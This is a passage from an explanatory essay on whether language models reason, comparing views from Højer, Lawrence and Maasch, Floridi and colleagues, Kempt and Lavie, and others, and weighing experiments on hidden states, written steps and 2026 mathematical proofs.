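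Wang also compared the best method of each type on three models, giving each method the same amount of compute. Methods that work on hidden states did best on GSM8K (by 1.9 points), methods that work on the text did best on HotpotQA (by 2.3), and methods that add computation did best on a selection of harder problems from MATH (by 3.4). No type was clearly best on a set of programming tasks.

These results don't give much support to Wang's recommendation that researchers look for reasoning in hidden states by default. Each hypothesis did best on one set of tasks, they were about even on the fourth set, and the margins were small. The recommendation depends on treating the GSM8K problems as ordinary and the others as special cases. HotpotQA was a special case partly because the experiment made the written plan necessary, but people also use models for difficult mathematics and programming.

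The hypotheses are also more compatible than they sound. Given a puzzle with shuffled premises about a thousand people, a standard transformer might compare two of the people by combining a few premises in its hidden states, writing down the result, and using it to combine the next few. Changing either the hidden states or the written result could then change the answer, and a longer chain of premises would need more computation.

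## Do language models reason under these definitions?

Researchers can accept all of these experiments and still disagree about whether language models reason. They plainly do under an undemanding definition. *Language and Thought* (2025) requires only that a system regularly draw reasonably good conclusions in many of the areas people reason about, such as causes, logic and mathematics, without relying on memorised text or something close to it. GPT-4 already met that standard. People who deny that models reason, or who accept it only with qualifications, use a more demanding definition.

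### Is a Markov process unable to reason?

Højer concludes that language models perform statistical inference and don't reason. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. The model is therefore a finite-order Markov process.
2. Training makes these probabilities match a body of text, and nothing in training enforces logic.
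3. So when a model's output looks logical, it is reproducing regularities in that text.
4. Reasoning means thinking in a logical and systematic way.
5. So language models don't reason.

A Markov process is one whose next state depends only on its present state, perhaps with some randomness. For a language model, the state is the text in the context window. "Finite-order" means that the window holds a limited number of tokens.

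The description is correct, but it says very little about how a model works. A window of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

possible contents. Nobody could store a separate list of probabilities for each, just as nobody could build Block's conversation machine. The network has to calculate the probabilities, and it might do so by combining premises or by favouring the first name in the puzzle. Either way, it is a Markov process.

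So is any computer with a finite memory. Suppose a program solves age puzzles by applying the transitivity rule exactly. Its state *s* is everything in its memory, and a fixed function *f* turns each state into the next:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = f(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This program is a Markov process without randomness, so if Markov processes can't reason, neither can it, nor can a theorem prover running on a laptop. People may not be able to either, if what a brain does next depends only on its present state and what it senses. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly allow for reasoning of this kind, as long as the present state contains everything needed for the next step. Describing a language model as a Markov process does imply that it can't use a premise that has dropped out of its context window, which limits how much it can reason about at once,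 much as forgetting does for people.

The argument therefore rests on the claim about training. Nothing in training guarantees logical output, but a learner can acquire a general method from examples without such a guarantee, as many pupils do when they learn to carry the 1. The small network that finds paths through trees learned from examples, and it developed a general method of climbing from the goal to the root. Millière and Buckner describe a similar case, in which a transformer learned to trace variables through short programs. Given "a = 7, b = a, c = b", for instance, such a model has to work out that c is 7. Early in training, the transformer relied on shallow heuristics, but it later developed a mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variables and values were.

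If the claim is that nothing in training even favours logic, it is out of date. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) point to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a model's final answer or its intermediate steps. Checking the steps rewards logic directly, while checking only the answer, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, rewards it to the extent that good steps lead to right answers. Højer mentions reinforcement learning but bases the argument on matching the statistics of text.

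Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain why predicting tokens and reasoning needn't be rival explanations. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic problem. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits whatever a model does, so we can't use it to predict which problems the model will solve. The hypothesis that a model combines premises by transitivity is more informative because it implies that the model will cope with new names and shuffled sentences, which could turn out to be false.

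Højer would like researchers to replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, to avoid some psychological connotations. But Højer also wants them to work on making this inference logical and systematic, and a model that achieved this would come very close to meeting the definition of reasoning in the argument above. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that models are not guaranteed to be logically consistent.

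### Reasoning zombies and human mistakes

Lawrence and Maasch are also concerned with guarantees. They borrow the philosophers' idea of a "zombie", which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. A *reasoning zombie* talks like a reasoner but lacks a valid internal process, and might instead guess its answers or recall them from memory. A perfect one, which would behave like a true reasoner in all circumstances, is purely theoretical. Lawrence and Maasch believe imperfect ones already exist, but they don't try to settle whether reasoning models are among them.

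Researchers can test for a valid process, unlike consciousness. An imperfect reasoning zombie will eventually make a revealing mistake, and researchers might identify even a perfect one by examining its mechanism. But they must first specify which rule the system should follow, because a language model could be a reasoner under its next-token rule and a zombie under the transitivity rule.

The demand for exactness seems to turn people into zombies too. Many people would accept this argument:

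- All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers.

Hardly anyone would accept "All flowers need water. All cats need water. So all cats are flowers", though it has the same form. Psychologists call this a content effect. The Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds, also shows it. People do better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models, and that the models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer.

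Someone who accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about cats isn't following a rule of logic exactly. Lawrence and Maasch could reply that this person is exactly following some other rule, such as "accept the argument if the conclusion is believable". But then they would have to say that any language model, however erratic, is exactly following some rule too. Or they could say that people know the right rule and sometimes fail to apply it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference allows for this, since a rule can be built into a system that often makes errors. Language models may also have the right rule and sometimes fail to apply it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can form a general circuit for syllogisms, which knowledge stored elsewhere in the network then overrides.

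Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about people, but if people also fail the standard, it can't distinguish human reasoning from a model's imitation of it. The standard makes more sense as a requirement for software in settings where occasional errors would be dangerous.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They therefore reject an argument by Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who hold that if models thought, they would be so irrational that we should conclude they don't think.

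Gottlieb and colleagues raise a different doubt, that models, if they think at all, may only associate. They look at how people change a model's behaviour, because associations change through repeated experience or through reward and punishment, but not in response to reasons. If a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" were then trained on enough ordinary text, it would stop following "sleep" with "furiously", much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. If human raters give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question", the model learns to avoid it, as an animal learns to avoid a shock. Changing the randomness of token choice also alters the output, but it doesn't target any particular link between thoughts.

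All this concerns how a model learns, and it may work differently afterwards. Children learn long division through repetition and marks, yet they learn a rule. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation is harder to classify, though they deny that it is a rational way of changing a model. But a model that changed its answer when someone corrected a premise, and kept it when someone objected without good reason, would be responding to reasons.

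### The appearance of an explanation

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, concentrate on abduction, the inference to what would best explain some facts. Their argument has three premises:

1. To infer the best explanation, a reasoner has to weigh hypotheses against the evidence and care whether they are true.
2. A language model chooses words by learned association, without weighing hypotheses or representing truth.
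3. Its training text is full of human explanations, so association is enough to produce text that looks like one.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that models only appear to perform abduction. In one of their examples, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model generates two possible explanations, a weak battery and thick engine oil, then picks the battery as more likely. They argue that the model was trained on many explanations of car trouble and is reproducing their pattern, including the final choice of the more likely cause.

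Models plausibly learn the form of explanations from text. Floridi and colleagues make the disputed claim that models have only association, and they support it mainly by describing how models learn and generate text. Experiments on models' internal states count against such a general claim. When researchers replaced Texas with California in Claude's hidden states as it answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An association between "Dallas" and "Austin" can't explain that change.

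A similar test of abduction is possible with the car. Suppose the user adds that the headlights are bright and the starter motor turns quickly. A mechanic would no longer suspect the battery. If a model revised its diagnosis correctly for many unusual combinations of symptoms, it would be hard to deny that it was weighing hypotheses against evidence, however it did so internally.

Floridi and colleagues might still deny that language models reason. They attribute success on difficult tasks to patterns in the training data, and failure on altered versions to a lack of comprehension. They expect the imitation to become more convincing as models improve. If they treat every success as imitation and every failure as evidence that models don't reason, no behaviour could count against their view. To make it testable, they would need to say what a reasoner would get right that an imitator would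 get wrong.

Failures aren't decisive either, because people make similar ones and we don't conclude that they can't reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son, saying, "That boy is my son!" Traditionally, the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died instead. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer too quickly.

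Floridi and colleagues also argue that people who see smoke infer a real fire, while a model only predicts the word "fire". Nwadike and colleagues reject the related requirement that a reasoner must have a model of the world, because it confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic puzzles have explicit rules, and a person can work out from a puzzle's clues whether Ann, Ben or Cara is oldest without having met them.

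Information does matter in the car example, and Floridi and colleagues' practical warning about it is sound. A model may offer a confident explanation when it should say that it doesn't know, and may cite studies that don't exist. Floridi and colleagues also treat the use of outside tools to check a model's hypotheses as further proof that the model can't check them itself. But a mechanic also needs a voltmeter to test a battery, and using one is part of reasoning well about the battery.

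### Simulated reasoning

Like Floridi and colleagues, Kempt and Lavie describe reasoning models as systems that imitate human reasoning without understanding or common sense, but they conclude that the imitation is a form of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they think "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, and it solves problems by using its own text to try out approaches and correct mistakes.

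They call this *simulated reasoning* and consider it brittle. One wrong step can spoil everything that follows, and a model without common sense may treat two problems the same way because they look alike. But they think critics are wrong to compare models with Aristotle or Newton, since most of us usually reason with rules of thumb we couldn't justify and methods we picked up by copying others.

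Imitating an activity sometimes involves actually doing it. An actor playing a waiter does the sum if he adds up the bill on stage, but not if he recites a total from the script. The audience may be unable to tell which he did, so a "purely behavioral" definition is too broad. Taken literally, it would mean that Block's machine reasons, unless "one's own intellectual capacity" is meant to exclude stored replies.

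Kempt and Lavie's argument is strongest when the written steps help to produce the answer. The steps often did so in the algebra problems that Lanham and colleagues used, where changing a step changed the answer. But the steps can't have worked as ordinary reasoning in the models that learned from records of the wrong mazes and still found correct paths. So simulated reasoning may be reasoning in some responses but not in others.

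### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Some claims about what language models can't do are now wrong. In December 2025, Floridi and colleagues wrote that a language model "proves nothing" and gave complex mathematics as an example of its unreliability. Kempt and Lavie report a 2024 argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg that systems that learn only from data can't achieve strict deduction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which it had formulated fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

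Nobody had these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them. The results also count against a more careful sceptical view that Millière and Buckner describe, that models succeed only on problems close enough to their training examples. Even if the new proofs recombine known techniques, mathematicians' proofs usually do too, so this isn't a reason to deny that models reason.

Lean checks only the finished proof, so the results are weaker evidence about the process that produced it. If a model used Lean to reject bad steps along the way, the model and Lean together could be reasoning validly by Lawrence and Maasch's definition even if the model alone was not. A correct proof also doesn't show that the model's written reasoning was faithful, or that the model will be reliable on everyday questions that have no checker.

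### Verdicts by definition

Millière and Buckner trace disputes of this kind to prior views about cognition, which determine what people count as evidence. If reasoning requires beliefs and models have none, then models don't reason, however many puzzles they solve. If it requires only a general procedure that works on structured representations, experiments on a model's internal mechanisms become important. Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on the more demanding views, but see growing evidence on the less demanding ones that transformers can reason in principle, "if not in practice".

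The table compares four definitions.

| Definition | Do language models reason? | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: drawing conclusions from available information | Yes, on many problems | Whether a particular answer came from the premises, from memory or from a shortcut |
| Nwadike and colleagues: search with a variable number of steps | Yes, when the written steps carry out the search and the model decides when to stop; generally not in a single forward pass | How often the written steps carry out the search |
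| Lawrence and Maasch: exact application of rules | Yes, trivially, if the rule is to calculate probabilities and pick a token; not established for rules of logic | Whether any model applies a logical rule exactly to every input |
| Boghossian: the Taking Condition, with responsibility for the conclusion | No | Whether a model could tacitly take premises to support a conclusion, if responsibility weren't required |

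Nwadike and colleagues' definition requires the number of steps to vary, so it would exclude the versions of Coconut and CODI that always took six hidden steps, even though those steps affected the answer.

Some of the disagreements are about what to call reasoning. *Language and Thought* requires reasonably good conclusions and Højer requires logical consistency, so they could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is reasoning. The disagreement between Floridi and colleagues and Kempt and Lavie is also largely about the word, since they agree that models learn to imitate human reasoning without understanding it. If both sides of a dispute make the same predictions about what a model will do with a new puzzle, or after a particular change to its hidden states, they probably disagree only about the word.

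Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether a model uses the second premise of the age puzzle to reach its answer, whether it abandons a conclusion only when given a good reason or whenever someone objects, and whether its error rate rises on problems outside its training data. The answers can differ between models, between tasks, and even between two responses to the same question, so "Do language models reason?" is often too general to have a single factual answer.

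The dispute over the Taking Condition is about what inference is, not just how to use the word. Boghossian thinks that inference is something a reasoner can be responsible for, and his critics think that this confuses inferring with reflecting on one's inferences. They already disagree about whether toddlers and dogs make inferences, and experiments on language models won't settle the dispute.
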